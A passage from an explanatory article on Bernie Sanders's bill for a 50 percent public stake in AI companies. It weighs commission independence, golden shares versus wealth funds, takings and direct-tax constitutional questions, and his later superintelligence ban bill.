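Much would also depend on who controlled the commission. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want a president like Trump to have this power. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the commission resembles the Federal Reserve, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, while the commissioners would serve five-year terms that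 the bill doesn't stagger, so one president might replace all seven at once.

### Separating the income from the votes

Company law allows shares that pay income but carry no votes, and shares that carry special voting rights but little income. A government could therefore choose separately how much income and how much voting power its shares give it.

| Proposal | Public's share of the gains | Public's say over safety |
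|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half the shares | Half the votes, and board seats |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's original plan | A smaller stake | Limited votes, possibly with board seats |
| Avi-Yonah's golden share | Not its main purpose | Special control rights |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A stake for every citizen | None |

Avi-Yonah doubts that the shares would raise much money, since AI companies rarely pay dividends. He considers regulation the main benefit of public ownership and would prefer a golden share, a special share that gives a government control rights however small its stake. Britain used golden shares when it privatised utilities, and the United States has one in US Steel. A golden share with a veto over model releases would avoid tied votes and work much like a licence. Avi-Yonah also suggests that the government may eventually need to regulate AI companies as public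 utilities and supervise them continuously.

OpenAI, by contrast, proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted by the Associated Press, but no votes with which to regulate the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders in June that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Under the assumptions behind the $1,030 payment, a 5 percent stake would pay each person about $103 a year.

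Norway's oil fund also avoids controlling companies. It holds no more than 10 percent of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. A fund like this would leave safety entirely to other laws, which is reasonable if those laws exist.

Trump and Altman later described a voluntary fund, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who fear that companies would hand over shares in return for weaker regulation. As with the Nvidia and AMD chip agreements, it would then be hard to tell whether officials had based their decisions on safety.

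### A tax or a seizure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the bill is plainly a taking, even if it is called a tax, because the government would acquire control of companies as well as money. If a court agreed, the government would owe roughly the value of the shares, $7 trillion, which would eliminate the public's gain.

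Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them, and that a tax doesn't require compensation. They admit that the hardest question is whether shares are fungible, or interchangeable like money, because courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands a specific asset. Publicly traded shares are close to cash, but half the votes in a private company are not.

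The bill's best precedent is a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1929. The court weakened that precedent in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it required compensation for raisins the government had demanded from growers. It said the Maryland case was different because the oysters had originally belonged to the state. Sanders's bill calls AI "a public resource", which could support a similar argument, but the government has never owned these companies' shares.

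The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. A state with 1 percent of the population would have to supply $70 billion of a $7 trillion tax, even if it had no AI companies. The bill avoids this requirement only if courts treat its tax as an excise, which is a tax on an activity, rather than as a tax on property. In *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage see real uncertainty about how the Supreme Court would rule on wealth taxes and advise Congress to draft with that in mind.

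### What has happened since June

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Munis. In August, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, claimed a bipartisan consensus for public co-ownership of AI. That may be true of the general idea, which Trump has also praised, but the consensus doesn't extend to a 50 percent voting stake. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

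A new attempt to pass the bill might have to split it. The tax might pass through budget reconciliation, but the rules on board seats and the separation of businesses may not qualify. The Senate could then pass a version that provides the income but not the voting power, which Sanders values more.

Sanders has proposed a separate instrument for safety. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have to authorise advanced models before companies could develop or release them (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). He called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on December 2, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive the bill in January. If Congress passed both bills, the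 department could refuse to authorise a model even if the fund's directors had voted to release it.
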